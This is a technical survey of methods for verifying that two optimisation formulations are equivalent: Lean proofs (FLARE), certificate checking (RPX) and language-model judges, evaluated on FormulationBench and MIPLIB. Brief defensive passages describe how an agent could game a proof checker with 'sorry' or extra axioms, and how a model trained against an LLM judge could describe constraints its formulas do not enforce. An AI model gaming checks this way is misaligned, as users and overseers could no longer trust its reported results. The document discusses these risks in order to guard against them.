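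An expert can review the map much faster than the whole model. The workshop's map has two lines, and a mistake such as pairing "desks" with "bookshelves" is easy to spot. Zhu and Xu store the map with every proof, so a reviewer can see which correspondence the proof depends on.

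## Proving a reformulation for every possible data set

ModelEquivBench proves its results for one data set. SOVER can leave costs as symbols, but it fixes the number of cities, products or periods in a model. A proof at the formulation level must hold for any change a user may later make to the data, including the size of the problem.

### Faults outside the tested data

EvoCut's constraint against triangles through the first city shows what tests can miss. Let $x_{ij} = 1$ if the tour goes directly from city $i$ to city $j$. One version of the constraint requires, for every two other cities $i$ and $j$,

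$$x_{1i} + x_{i1} + x_{1j} + x_{j1} + x_{ij} + x_{ji} \le 2.$$

For a valid tour, the sum exceeds 2 only when there are three cities, and the constraint then removes every tour.

EvoCut's screening of its proposals could not have found this. *LLM-Guided Evolution of Symbolic Acceleration Inequality Families for MILP* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025), the current version of the EvoCut paper, describes the screening and renames the system SAGE. The system keeps a set of constraints only if a stored solution stays feasible on each of a few sample instances, two by default, and the constraints remove at least one fractional solution of a relaxation. Yazdani and colleagues claim only that the surviving constraints passed these tests and sped up the solver, not that they are valid.

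The researchers later ran a larger check on separate test instances. In all 287 cases where the solver had proved a plan optimal within 48 hours, the selected constraints left that plan feasible. This is good evidence for instances that resemble the tested ones, but the check covered only one plan per instance and included no tiny networks. On a pickup-and-delivery benchmark, the solver did not prove a plan optimal for any of the 165 instances, so the researchers could only confirm that the two models' bounds were consistent.

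The decimal-digit rewriting fails at the other end of the range, when the data are too large for its fixed number of digits. Robbins and colleagues therefore label it invalid in FormulationBench, although EquivaFormulation labels it equivalent. The rewriting would be valid for all admissible data if the formulation either set an explicit upper limit on the data or computed the number of digits from them.

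### How FLARE builds and checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A person or a program writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a checker verifies every step. The theorem can begin with "for any number of cities and any distances between them", so one proof can cover infinitely many data sets. *Verified reductions for optimization* (Bentkamp, Fernández Mir and Avigad, 2023) had already introduced a Lean framework for proving that one optimisation problem reduces to another. In FLARE, a language-model agent writes the proof.

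The agent receives a written description of each formulation, a Python program that solves each one, and a fixed rule for converting the reference's data into the candidate's. The procedure then has four steps:

1. The agent translates both formulations into Lean. Each translation has four parts: the admissible data, the variables, the conditions for a feasible plan, and the objective.
2. The agent states the claim that the candidate is a constructive reformulation of the reference. In Lean, this claim is a form with nine fields. Four hold the maps for the data, the plans in each direction and the objective values, and five hold proofs that these maps meet the definition's conditions.
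3. The agent fills in the fields. While it works, a Lean server shows it what remains to be proved at any line and reports errors.
4. A separate program checks the result. All files must compile, and the completed form must be present. The program rejects any proof that uses `sorry`, a Lean command that skips a step, or that adds an axiom to Lean's three standard ones.

Without the last check, the agent could skip the hard part of the proof or assume as an axiom what it had to prove. The instructions also forbid the agent from changing the data map or inventing assumptions about the data.

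However, the final check does not compare the Lean translation with the original formulations. If the agent's translation admitted only networks with at least four cities, Lean would accept a correct proof that EvoCut's constraint is harmless, but the proof would be about a different formulation from the one the user supplied. Robbins and colleagues therefore had a language model audit every translation from their main experiment, and people reviewed a selection. Neither audit found an unfaithful translation. A conventional program that converts a modelling language such as AMPL into Lean would remove the risk of an unfaithful translation, provided the program is correct, but FLARE does not yet include one.

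### The proof for two travelling-salesman models

The Dantzig–Fulkerson–Johnson (DFJ) and Miller–Tucker–Zemlin (MTZ) formulations show what such a proof involves. Take DFJ as the reference and MTZ as the candidate. Both require one leg out of every city and one leg into it, and they differ in how they prevent separate loops. DFJ requires, for every non-empty set $S$ that leaves out at least one city,

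$$\sum_{i,j \in S} x_{ij} \le |S| - 1.$$

MTZ gives each city a position $u_i$. The first city has position 1, and the others have positions between 2 and $n$, the number of cities. For any two different cities $i$ and $j$ other than the first, MTZ requires

$$u_i - u_j + n x_{ij} \le n - 1.$$

If the tour goes from $i$ to $j$, this becomes $u_j \ge u_i + 1$, so the position has to rise along the leg.

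Both formulations use the same data and add up the same distances, so the data map and the objective map change nothing. The main task is to prove that each map between the plans produces feasible plans.

**From MTZ to DFJ.** The backward map drops the positions. Suppose the remaining legs broke the DFJ constraint for some set $S$. Then every leg that starts in $S$ would also end in $S$. Each city has exactly one incoming leg, so no leg could enter $S$ from outside, and the cities outside $S$ would also form closed loops. The first city is either in $S$ or outside it, so at least one loop on the other side avoids it. The position rises by at least 1 on every leg of this loop, so going all the way round from any city on the loop would require that city's position to be higher than itself, which is impossible.

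**From DFJ to MTZ.** The forward map keeps the legs and sets $u_i$ to the position of city $i$ in the tour. The proof must first show that every city has a position. Following the legs from the first city eventually leads back to it. If this loop missed a city, the cities on it would form a set $S$ with $|S|$ internal legs, which DFJ forbids. The MTZ constraints then hold for every pair. If $x_{ij} = 1$, the positions differ by 1, so the two sides are equal. If $x_{ij} = 0$, both positions lie between 2 and $n$, so their difference is at most $n - 2$.

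The Lean version is longer because it has to justify steps that a reader would accept at once. For example, Lean functions return an output for every input, so the forward map must assign positions even when the legs do not form a tour.

The same argument shows where EvoCut's constraint fails. The constraint is the DFJ constraint for the set $S = \{1, i, j\}$, which DFJ includes only if $S$ leaves out at least one city. This is always true with four or more cities, so the proof is immediate. With three cities, $S$ contains every city, so DFJ has no such constraint and the statement to be proved is false.

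### FormulationBench

To test FLARE, Robbins and colleagues assembled 20 problems with 109 formulations between them. They form 89 pairs, of which 63 are valid reformulations and 26 are not. The problems come from three sources:

- Five come from EquivaFormulation, chosen at random. The researchers left out its added valid inequalities, which hold only for particular instances.
- Seven come from EvoCut. Each pair consists of the original formulation and the same formulation with one of EvoCut's constraints added.
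- Eight come from a 2025 working paper by Nathan Ferchtandiker and colleagues on finding efficient formulations with language models. Each has a slow and a fast formulation of a practical problem, such as air traffic or the distribution of food aid.

The experiments use only the 54 pairs from the 16 NP-hard problems, because the definition is too permissive on easier problems. Of these pairs, 42 are valid and 12 are not.

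Each pair has a fixed data map, and each valid pair also has a proof in Lean. The researchers wrote down assumptions that the original sources had left implicit, because a proof can use only stated facts. They translated the nine travelling-salesman formulations by hand and had Claude Code, a coding agent, translate the other 100. A PhD student who specialises in operations research reviewed all 109 translations line by line and found no errors.

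This makes the labels more reliable than those of a dataset built only by automatic rewriting. If the translations are faithful, the 63 positive labels follow from checked proofs, while the negative labels depend on human arguments. The invalid pairs are also a fairly narrow test. Of the 12 invalid pairs in the NP-hard subset, eight come from EquivaFormulation's standard rewritings and three are travelling-salesman constraints that fail only with two or three cities.

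### Faults in published rewritings

While preparing the collection, Robbins and colleagues found that five of the 43 constraints EvoCut proposed were invalid cuts. Three of these concern the travelling-salesman problem. Two forbid triangles through the first city, and the third forbids going from one city to another and straight back, which is the only possible tour when there are two cities. The researchers acknowledge that nobody needs a solver for such small networks, but say that anyone who uses the constraints should state the minimum number of cities.

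The other two come from a tiling puzzle in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to cover an $N \times N$ grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one hole in every row and column. One constraint requires the cell immediately to the left of each hole, except holes in the first column, to be the bottom-right corner of a tile. The other requires the cell immediately to the right of each hole, except holes in the last column, to be the top-left corner of a tile. Robbins and colleagues give a tiling of the $3 \times 3$ grid, with holes along the diagonal, that breaks both constraints. It uses four tiles, the minimum for that grid, so each constraint rules out an optimal tiling.

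The constraints still allow an optimal plan on that grid. In the counterexample, one tile covers the last two squares of the first column and another covers the first two squares of the last column. Laying these two tiles horizontally, along the top and bottom rows, gives a different four-tile tiling, which satisfies both constraints. The counterexample therefore proves that the constraints are not valid cuts, but it leaves open whether they ever change the optimal value. It also doesn't show that they breach the constructive definition. The grid allows tilings with 4, 5 and 6 tiles both with and without the constraints, so every removed tiling can map to a remaining one with the same number of tiles. On this evidence, the constraints could be a form of symmetry breaking.

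FLARE also failed to certify four of the eight pairs from Ferchtandiker and colleagues. The reasons differ a lot:

| Problem | Difference between the formulations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic | One rewards a plane for every period it spends at a location, the other only for arriving | Different objectives |
| Disaster-relief hubs | One makes a single hub serve each region, the other lets several hubs share it | Different feasible plans, and sometimes different optimal values |
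| Open-pit mining | One is a deliberate relaxation of the other | Expected to fail the definition |
| Food aid | One charges for surplus food and excludes circular shipments, the other does neither | The formulations differ only on plans that are not optimal |

The air-traffic and relief-hub pairs contain real modelling differences. Suppose one relief hub serves a region at no cost but takes 2 days, while another costs 1 and takes no time. The average delivery time cannot exceed 1 day. If the hubs can share the region, each supplies half of it and the total cost is 0.5. If a single hub must serve the whole region, only the second is fast enough and the cost is 1. A user who switched to the faster formulation could get a plan that the original forbids.

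The food-aid pair is different, because an optimal plan never ships surplus food or sends food in a circle. One of its formulations is a reformulation of the other in Audet's sense, so a user who wants only the best plan would lose nothing by using it. Both formulations are also linear programs, which the researchers exclude from their definition. Counting this pair and the mining pair among four "invalid reformulations" therefore overstates the number of modelling errors.

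### When the agent finds no proof

A completed proof establishes the claim, provided that the translation is faithful, but the lack of a proof does not refute it. The candidate may be wrong, or the agent may have failed to find the right maps or run out of time. FLARE never proves that a candidate is invalid. Even a proof that no suitable maps exist would apply only to the fixed data map, and another data map might make the pair valid. The natural verdict without a proof is "not decided", but in the experiments the lack of a proof counts as a rejection.

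The choice of language model affects how often this leads to a false rejection. Robbins and colleagues ran FLARE once with each of three models, allowing up to 30 minutes per pair. The table gives the number of valid pairs for which the agent produced no acceptable proof.

| Source of the pairs | Valid pairs | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquivaFormulation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
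| EvoCut | 25 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Ferchtandiker and colleagues | 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro falsely rejected 26% of the valid pairs, and eight of its 11 failures were due to the time limit. The language models also ran in different agent programs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. All three configurations certified every valid EquivaFormulation pair. The harder proofs often need standard results about networks that Lean's library lacks, so the agent has to prove those too.

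None of the three configurations certified any of the 12 invalid pairs, but zero errors in 12 cases is compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to about 22%. Lean does not accept a proof of a false statement, so a false acceptance would require an unfaithful translation. The audits of the translations are therefore more reassuring than this count.

A certificate also doesn't prove that the backward map runs in polynomial time, as the definition requires. FLARE's Lean version omits this condition because proofs about running time would add a lot of work. Lean's standard axioms even allow a map that selects a suitable plan without giving a method for finding it. A certificate with such a map would still prove that the objective values of the two formulations correspond, but it would not give the user a practical way to recover a solution. In the experiments, all the backward maps could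 be computed in polynomial time.

Finally, a correct rewriting may fall outside the definition, as the food-aid pair and the merged network switches do. A better language model would not help with these cases, because the statement to be proved is false.

### RPX: proofs for one large instance

RPX takes two MILPs with all their numbers filled in and a certificate that someone else has written, and it checks the certificate without solving either model. Because it checks only concrete instances, it cannot show that a reformulation will work on new data. In exchange, it can handle models far larger than those in FormulationBench, which come from academic test collections. It returns "accepted", "invalid" or, if the check exceeds its budget, "resource limit".

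For each direction, the certificate gives a formula for every variable of the other model. RPX substitutes these formulas into every bound, constraint and whole-number requirement of that model, and into the comparison of the two objectives. Each resulting condition must follow from the constraints of the model that the plan came from. RPX generates the list of conditions itself, so a certificate cannot omit any of them.

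The allowed steps include adding multiples of constraints, as in a Farkas proof. RPX also allows rounding and splitting into cases, so it can prove cuts that hold only for whole numbers. Farkas multipliers alone cannot prove these cuts.

The network with two switches needs both extra steps. Its opening variables are $a$ and $b$, and the certificate splits the plans by the quantity $q$:

- If $q = 0$, the new switch stays closed and costs nothing, while the old switches cost at least nothing.
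- If $q \ge 1$, the constraint $q \le 2a$ gives $a \ge \tfrac12$, and rounding gives $a \ge 1$. The same argument gives $b \ge 1$. The old switches therefore cost $a + 2b \ge 3$, which is at least the price of the new one.

The complete certificate for both directions takes 20 lines.

### Recovering many variables together

Splitting into cases becomes impractical when a model contains many independent selections. Six selections with four possible states each have $4^6 = 4096$ combinations. Bai and colleagues therefore added six fixed rules that reconstruct common groups of variables in one step. One of them recovers yes/no variables from the number of the selected option. In a test with six selections, the certificate that used this rule was 3,326 bytes, while the one that listed all the cases was almost 10 megabytes and took about 1,700 times as long to check.

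Another rule turns fractional flows through a network into whole ones. Suppose half a unit travels along a route that costs 2 per unit and half along a route that costs 4, for a total cost of 3. Rounding each link separately could leave goods stranded at a junction. Sending the whole unit along the cheaper route costs 2 and keeps every junction balanced.

The general proof repeats this kind of shift. As long as some links carry fractional amounts, those links contain a cycle, and moving flow around it in one of the two directions does not raise the cost. The shift continues until one of these links reaches 0 or 1, so each repetition leaves fewer links with fractional amounts. The rule applies when every link carries between 0 and 1 unit and the net flow at every junction is a whole number.

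An agent's rewriting of one test instance, neos-4532248-waihi, depends on this result. The instance has 145 blocks, each with 574 options, at most one of which may be selected. The agent allowed fractional selections and replaced 83,230 cost constraints with 145. The rule proves that any fractional selection can be turned into a whole one that costs no more, so the much smaller model has the same optimal value.

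### Results on 240 library models

Bai and colleagues tested RPX on all 240 instances of the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set. An AI agent had 30 minutes to rewrite each instance and was instructed to justify its changes or report that it had found no justified improvement. RPX accepted a certificate for every pair.

| Measure | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read and check a certificate | 0.312 seconds | 57.8 seconds |
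| Size of the certificate | 8.46 megabytes | 1.06 gigabytes |
| Peak memory | 69 mebibytes | 4.16 gibibytes |

The source models have up to 1.43 million variables. In the median pair, the rewritten model had 11% fewer variables and 18% fewer constraints. Some changes were much larger. In square47, the agent reduced the number of non-zero coefficients from 27.3 million to 138,331 by cancelling repeated terms between equations. RPX checked that pair in 10.1 seconds.

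The 240 acceptances show that the checker can handle models of this size and variety. They do not measure how often an agent rewrites a model correctly or can prove that it has. Bai and colleagues prepared the certificates after selecting the rewritten models, and their timings exclude that preparation. The researchers also did not measure whether the smaller models solve faster.

Some of the rewritings would be useless at the formulation level. The instance enlight_hard has only one feasible solution, and the agent's version fixes every variable to its value in that solution. This is correct for the given data, and the certificate proves that no other solution exists, but the rewritten model contains nothing a user could apply to new data.

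The researchers tested the checker extensively. RPX rejected all 12,544 certificates that they had corrupted in 49 ways. It also rejected all 240 valid certificates that they had attached to the wrong pair of models. In another 50,000 trials with random changes, it accepted 152 altered certificates, and an independent check confirmed that these were still valid. But no formal proof covers the checker's 3,893 lines of code, so users have to trust that code and the code that reads the model files.

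### Symmetry breaking and certified presolve

RPX can accept symmetry breaking, which SOVER's definition rules out. For the two identical vans, a certificate splits the plans by which van carries the heavier load and swaps the vans in one of the two cases. Listing cases works poorly for larger fleets, because ten vans can be ordered in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways and none of RPX's six rules sorts identical objects.

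Researchers who certify solvers' work have developed other proof systems for this purpose. Bai and colleagues cite systems that certify symmetry and dominance arguments, developed by Bart Bogaerts and colleagues and by Jasper van Doornmalen and colleagues. A dominance argument justifies removing a plan by showing how to turn it into another that is at least as good.

Such arguments need care when a program adds several constraints. For two identical vans with loads $L_1$ and $L_2$, either $L_1 \ge L_2$ or $L_2 \ge L_1$ can be added safely on its own. Together they force the loads to be equal, which may remove every optimal plan. Valid cuts do not have this problem, because none of them removes a whole-number solution. A system like EvoCut would therefore have to check together all the constraints that remove feasible plans, even if each one has passed its own test.

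Presolve, the simplification that a solver performs before its main search, also produces a rewritten model that users have to trust. Alexander Hoen and colleagues certify presolve for models with only yes/no variables by logging each reduction so that a separate program, VeriPB, can check it. This suits a solver, which applies a known sequence of reductions. An agent may rewrite a model without keeping such a log, and RPX does not need one because it checks only the original model, the final model and the certificate that links them.

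## Asking a language model for the verdict

One can also put both formulations into one prompt and ask a language model whether they are equivalent. This is much simpler than a formal proof and needs no solver or map between the variables. A language model can also read what the variables stand for, so it might notice that a candidate has confused desks with bookshelves, a mistake that graph matching and random data both miss. However, only the language model's own reasoning supports the verdict.

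### The plain judge of 2025

Zhai and colleagues tested a judge of this kind as a baseline for EquivaMap. Its prompt contains a file for each formulation that describes the problem in words, lists the parameters and variables, and gives the constraints and objective as both formulas and code. The data stay symbolic. They instructed the language model to write one or two sentences of explanation, then answer "Equivalent" if the two are "the same formulation" and "Not Equivalent" if they differ or if it is not sure.

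The pairs come from EquivaFormulation, the dataset of automatically rewritten textbook problems.

| Type of change | Same problem? | Correct verdicts | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective moved into a constraint | yes | 210 of 232 | 91.2% |
| Rescaling | yes | 130 of 193 | 69.9% |
| Decimal digits | yes | 91 of 167 | 53.1% |
| Slack variables | yes | 60 of 193 | 36.1% |
| Split variables | yes | 51 of 192 | 24.4% |
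| Valid inequalities | yes | 6 of 234 | 3.3% |
| Unrelated model | no | 226 of 229 | 98.7% |
| Deleted constraints | no | 163 of 173 | 93.6% |
| Unrelated feasibility problem | no | 229 of 229 | 100% |

For each equivalent type, the reported accuracy is the average of the LP and MILP percentages, so it differs slightly from the percentage calculated from the counts. Overall, the judge accepted 45% of the equivalent pairs and 2% of the non-equivalent pairs.

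The judge scored highly on pairs that describe different problems partly because it rejects pairs readily. It accepted 2.6% of the pairs with a valid inequality and 5.8% of the pairs with deleted constraints. For these changes, an acceptance was therefore no evidence that the two models described the same problem.

The prompt probably explains some of the rejections. In operations research, a model with an added cut is usually called a different formulation of the same problem, so "Not Equivalent" is a defensible answer to the question as worded. The instruction about uncertainty also favours that answer in doubtful cases. An answer of one or two sentences leaves little room to work out whether a cut removes any solutions, which matters for an older language model that reasons in the text it writes. Zhai and colleagues used GPT-4 to find EquivaMap's maps and name no other language model for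 the judge.

The judge accepted 91% of the pairs in which the objective was moved into a constraint. That change also produces a different formulation, so a literal reading of "the same formulation" doesn't fully explain the judge's verdicts. The score also suggests that new names rarely confused the judge, since the dataset renames the variables and rewords their descriptions in every pair.

Another danger is that a judge may rely on the candidate's description and accept a formulation with missing constraints. In the published prompt's example, a laundromat wants to buy as few washing machines as possible. The candidate's description mentions the limit on energy, the maximum share of top-loading machines and the minimum number of front-loading ones, but its list of constraints omits all three and contains only the number of items to wash each day.

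### A judge that knows the definition and the assumptions

FLARE-NL, which Robbins and colleagues built as a fast substitute for FLARE's proofs, also asks for a verdict in a single prompt, but the prompt contains much more. It includes:

- both formulations in a common template, with their assumptions listed;
- the full definition of a constructive reformulation;
- the fixed rule that converts the reference's data into the candidate's.

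The instructions tell the language model to assume nothing that the formulations do not state, and to reject the candidate if uncertain. The model reasons first, then returns a short summary and a verdict of true or false.

Robbins and colleagues ran the judge three times on the 54 pairs from FormulationBench's NP-hard problems. With Opus 5, all 162 verdicts were correct, including those on the five valid pairs that EquivaMap rejected because they need a non-linear map and the five invalid pairs with decimal digits or faulty cuts that EquivaMap accepted.

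Repeating a run adds little information about new problems, so the judge's perfect score is based on only 42 valid pairs and 12 invalid ones. That score is compatible with a false-rejection rate of up to about 7% and, as with FLARE, a false-acceptance rate of up to about 22%. Unlike FLARE, the judge has no proof checker to stop it from accepting a false claim.

The researchers then removed parts of the prompt to see which mattered. One variant left out the definition. The other dropped the ban on new assumptions and also deleted the assumptions and constraints that the original sources had left implicit.

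| Language model | Prompt | Accuracy | False rejections, of 126 | False acceptances, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | full | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| | no definition | 96.3% | 6 | 0 |
| | free to add assumptions | 93.2% | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | full | 96.3% | 6 | 0 |
| | no definition | 96.3% | 6 | 0 |
| | free to add assumptions | 75.9% | 33 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | full | 95.1% | 8 | 0 |
| | no definition | 92.0% | 13 | 0 |
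| | free to add assumptions | 80.9% | 26 | 5 |

Leaving out the definition did little harm. It caused no false acceptances, and GPT-5.6 Sol's totals did not change. These language models have probably learned from textbooks and papers roughly what a reformulation is, so the definition matters mainly in borderline cases.

DeepSeek reached its output limit before giving a verdict in 22 of its 486 runs across the three prompts. The researchers counted these runs as rejections, though "not decided" would describe them better.

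### Why missing assumptions do the most harm

A language model can recall a standard definition, but it cannot look up what a particular user assumes about the data. Suppose a company is choosing which warehouses to open, and a candidate formulation adds the constraint that at least one must open. If total demand is always positive, the constraint removes no feasible plan. But if demand can be zero, the constraint rules out the cheapest plan for that case, which is to open none.

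Few people would think to write "total demand is positive" in a problem description. Without that sentence, a language model will accept the candidate if it assumes positive demand and reject it if it allows any possible value. Both readings are sensible, so the description has to state the assumption to settle which one applies.

A guess about the size of a problem can lead a judge to accept a faulty formulation. EvoCut's faulty travelling-salesman constraints, for example, fail only with two or three cities. FormulationBench allows networks that small, but a judge that assumes a realistic size will miss the fault. The instruction to add no assumptions requires the judge to consider the small cases. The published totals do not show which pairs account for the false acceptances in the table, but these constraints are likely candidates.

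Most of the additional errors were false rejections, though some of these rejections may have been correct given only the text in the prompt. Robbins and colleagues labelled the pairs with every assumption included. If a rewriting is valid only for positive demand and the prompt no longer says that demand is positive, the label is still "valid", even though the formulation as written allows a counterexample. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 11 of the 42 valid pairs in each run with this prompt. The prompt still included the instruction to reject when uncertain, which may have contributed because it made any gap in the text grounds for rejection.

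The variant also can't separate the effect of removing the listed assumptions from the effect of lifting the ban on inventing information, because it does both at once. Keeping the assumptions and lifting only the ban would test the second effect alone.

Knowing which assumptions to list is the hard part in practice. The researchers could use their Lean proofs to identify them, but someone with a new problem has no such proofs. A more useful judge could return a conditional verdict, such as "equivalent if total demand is positive", and the user could then confirm or deny the condition. Neither prompt allows this, since both require a yes or a no, with doubt counted as a no.

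### What changed between the two studies

The two studies differ in nearly every respect, so the rise from 3.3% on valid inequalities to 100% overall may not be due to a better prompt.

| | Plain judge | FLARE-NL |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | probably GPT-4 | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Reasoning before the answer | one or two sentences | extended |
| Question | are these "the same formulation"? | does the candidate meet this definition? |
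| Assumptions about the data | none listed separately | listed, with a ban on new ones |
| Map between the data | not given | given |
| If uncertain | reject | reject |
| Test pairs | 1,842 rewritten textbook pairs | 54 pairs from NP-hard problems |
| Integer replaced by a fixed number of digits | labelled equivalent | labelled invalid |

Both prompts tell the language model to reject when uncertain, so that instruction alone cannot explain why the plain judge rejected so much more often. The two tests also label pairs that differ in decimal digits differently. The plain judge's test counted its 76 rejections of such pairs as errors, while FLARE-NL's test counted rejecting its two such pairs as correct. Under the stricter standard, the plain judge's 76 rejections would also have been correct.

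Neither study separates the effects of the language model, the prompt and the test pairs, but a smaller test by Robbins and colleagues provides some clues. They gave the full FLARE-NL prompt to seven language models with reasoning switched off, on eight travelling-salesman pairs, five of them valid, with three runs each.

| Language model | Valid pairs accepted without reasoning, of 15 | With reasoning, of 15 |
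|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Sonnet 5 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 12 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | not tested |

GPT-4.1 rejected every pair, valid or not, even though its prompt contained the definition and all the assumptions, so a careful prompt is not enough for a weaker model. Switching on reasoning removed all the errors for the two DeepSeek models, with the same prompt and pairs. The strongest models did not need reasoning switched on, perhaps because they worked through the problem in their visible answers instead. Opus 5 took longer without reasoning (22.2 seconds) than with it (16.5 seconds).

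Neither study tested the opposite combination, the 2025 prompt with a 2026 language model. The closest test used a prompt that left out the definition but kept the assumptions and the data map, and Opus 5 still scored 96.3%. The evidence suggests that stronger language models and longer reasoning account for much of the improvement. The plain judge's scores are now mainly of historical interest and aren't good evidence about current judges.

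### Judges in benchmarks, and agreement with experts

Benchmarks also use language models to grade candidates on a scale. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can build an optimisation model from a description and separate data tables, some of which contain irrelevant columns or lack a value that has to be predicted. For one of the benchmark's three scores, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, compares the candidate's constraints and parameter values with the reference's and awards between 0 and 10 points.

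The researchers compared these scores with 108 manual ratings. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two graders put all the candidates in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated, was 0.39. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation was 0.30, so the judge's scores account for only about 9% of the variation in the manual ones. With 108 ratings, the true Pearson correlation is plausibly between about 0.12 and 0.46.

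This is poor agreement, and a benchmark should not rank language models by such a score alone. The result is weaker evidence about FLARE-NL, which uses much stronger language models and answers a precisely defined question. A score out of 10 also requires deciding how much each error matters, and two experts could disagree about that even if they found the same errors.

Liu and colleagues also used language models as reviewers while building the benchmark. They wanted each altered task to keep the original feasible set and best plan, but their formal condition covers only the optimal value. If an alteration dropped a constraint like the workshop's cap on bookshelves, comparing optimal values would not reveal the error, and only the reviewers could catch it.

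A language model can also judge a narrower question, such as which modelling technique an answer uses. Li and colleagues had a frontier language model label the technique in all 6,171 answers from their study of slow models. The labels record whether an answer uses the intended technique or an equivalent, another technique, or none that the judge could identify. They measured correctness and speed separately by running the code, and inspected a selection of answers by hand. Recognising a technique is easier than proving that two models agree, and a wrong label cannot cause an incorrect model to be counted as correct.

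Zhu and Xu object to any single verdict of "equivalent" because it merges several questions and usually comes without evidence that someone else can recheck. A better prompt can address part of this objection by asking a separate question for each entry in their profile. It can also require a judge that answers "different" to name a plan that only one of the formulations allows. A program can then check that plan, but a verdict of "equivalent" would still need a proof.

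### Order and wording

A judge's verdict can depend heavily on the prompt. In FLARE-NL's ablation, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points when the assumptions and one instruction were removed from the prompt. Repeated runs of the same prompt do not measure this sensitivity. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same accuracy in all three runs of each prompt, including its worst prompt.

A tester can measure a judge's sensitivity to order without any labels, because listing the constraints in another order should never change the verdict. Nor should renaming the variables consistently. Swapping the two formulations is also a useful test, but it needs care because many definitions of equivalence apply in only one direction. If both formulations use the same data and both solution maps are quick to compute, the maps in a constructive reformulation can normally swap roles, so the verdict should stay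 the same. A judge that changes its answer is wrong in at least one case. Neither Zhai and colleagues nor Robbins and colleagues report such a test of their judges.

Replacing the names "desks" and "bookshelves" with $x$ and $y$ prevents a judge from relying on familiar words, but it also removes the information the judge needs to notice that a candidate has confused the two products. Consistently replacing them with other meaningful names keeps that information.

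### Training and searching against a judge

A judge that works well on a fixed set of candidates may work much worse when another program searches for candidates the judge will accept. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of incorrect candidates, roughly the plain judge's rate. If a search produces 100 incorrect candidates and the errors are independent, the judge has an 87% chance of accepting at least one. SemOPT's search is exposed to this risk because it uses a trained language model to score candidates for faithfulness.

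A language model trained against a judge that relies on a candidate's descriptions could likewise learn to describe requirements that its formulas do not enforce, as in the laundromat example. Training against the plain judge would also discourage correct rewritings, since it rejected nearly all those that added a valid inequality and most that added slack variables.

One precaution is to build the judge's input from the optimisation model that the code exports, so that a candidate's comments and descriptions cannot influence the verdict. The judge would still need a trusted list of what each variable means. Another precaution is to recheck a random sample of the accepted attempts with a different method throughout training, because the false-acceptance rate measured at the start may change.

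Robbins and colleagues suggest using FLARE-NL to screen candidates and FLARE to certify the ones that pass. The proof stage would stop a candidate that the judge had wrongly accepted, if the translation into Lean is faithful, but it would not recover a sound candidate that the judge had rejected. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, screening would have lost two of the 42 valid pairs in each run.

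## Error rates and costs compared

Researchers mostly tested these checks on different pairs of formulations, so the error rates are hard to compare. Two studies each ran several checks on a single set of pairs, but one set was small and hard and the other was large and easier. The only check tested in both studies looks much better on the easier set.

### Four checks on 54 hard pairs

Robbins and colleagues compared four checks on the NP-hard part of FormulationBench, which has 42 valid pairs and 12 invalid ones. The checks were value comparison on one data set, EquivaMap's mapping test, FLARE's proofs in Lean, and the language-model judge FLARE-NL. The last three used Opus 5 and received the same list of assumptions about the data. FLARE ran once because of its price, and the others ran three times.

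| Check | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value comparison | 21 of 36 (58%) | 6 of 126 (5%) | 83.3% |
| EquivaMap | 15 of 36 (42%) | 15 of 126 (12%) | 81.5% |
| FLARE | 0 of 12 | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| FLARE-NL | 0 of 36 | 0 of 126 | 100% |

An accuracy of about 80% is poor here, because a program that accepted every pair would score 77.8%.

In each of the three runs, value comparison wrongly accepted 7 of the 12 invalid pairs, and EquivaMap wrongly accepted 5. All the errors fall into five kinds of change.

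| Change | Pairs | Right verdict | Value comparison | EquivaMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number written in a fixed number of digits | 2 | reject | accepts | accepts |
| Invalid cut | 3 | reject | accepts | accepts |
| Different problem with the same optimal value | 2 | reject | accepts | rejects |
| Rescaled objective | 2 | accept | rejects | accepts |
| Valid rewriting that needs a non-linear map | 5 | accept | accepts | rejects |

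All four checks judged the other 40 pairs correctly. Value comparison and EquivaMap disagreed on nine pairs. EquivaMap was right on four of them and value comparison on five, so the experiment does not show that either is more accurate. Accepting a pair only when both checks accept it would still let five invalid pairs through and reject seven valid ones. In those five, equivalence fails only with very large numbers or very small networks, which neither check tried.

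### How much 12 invalid pairs can show

If a check wrongly accepts a share $f$ of invalid pairs, the probability that it makes no error on $n$ independent ones is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with zero errors at 95% confidence:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The earlier bounds of 22% for 12 invalid pairs and 7% for 42 valid pairs come from this. Counting all 36 of FLARE-NL's judgements on invalid pairs would lower the first bound to 8%, but these are repeated judgements of the same 12 pairs.

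The 12 invalid pairs may not all be independent. Eight come from two textbook problems, three from the travelling-salesman problem and one from a fourth problem. If a check that succeeds on one pair from a problem always succeeds on that problem's other pairs, there are only four independent cases and the bound rises to 53%. This uncertainty matters more for FLARE-NL than for FLARE, because Lean checks FLARE's proofs.

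The false-acceptance rates for the other two checks are just as uncertain, with 95% intervals of about 28% to 85% for value comparison and 15% to 72% for EquivaMap.

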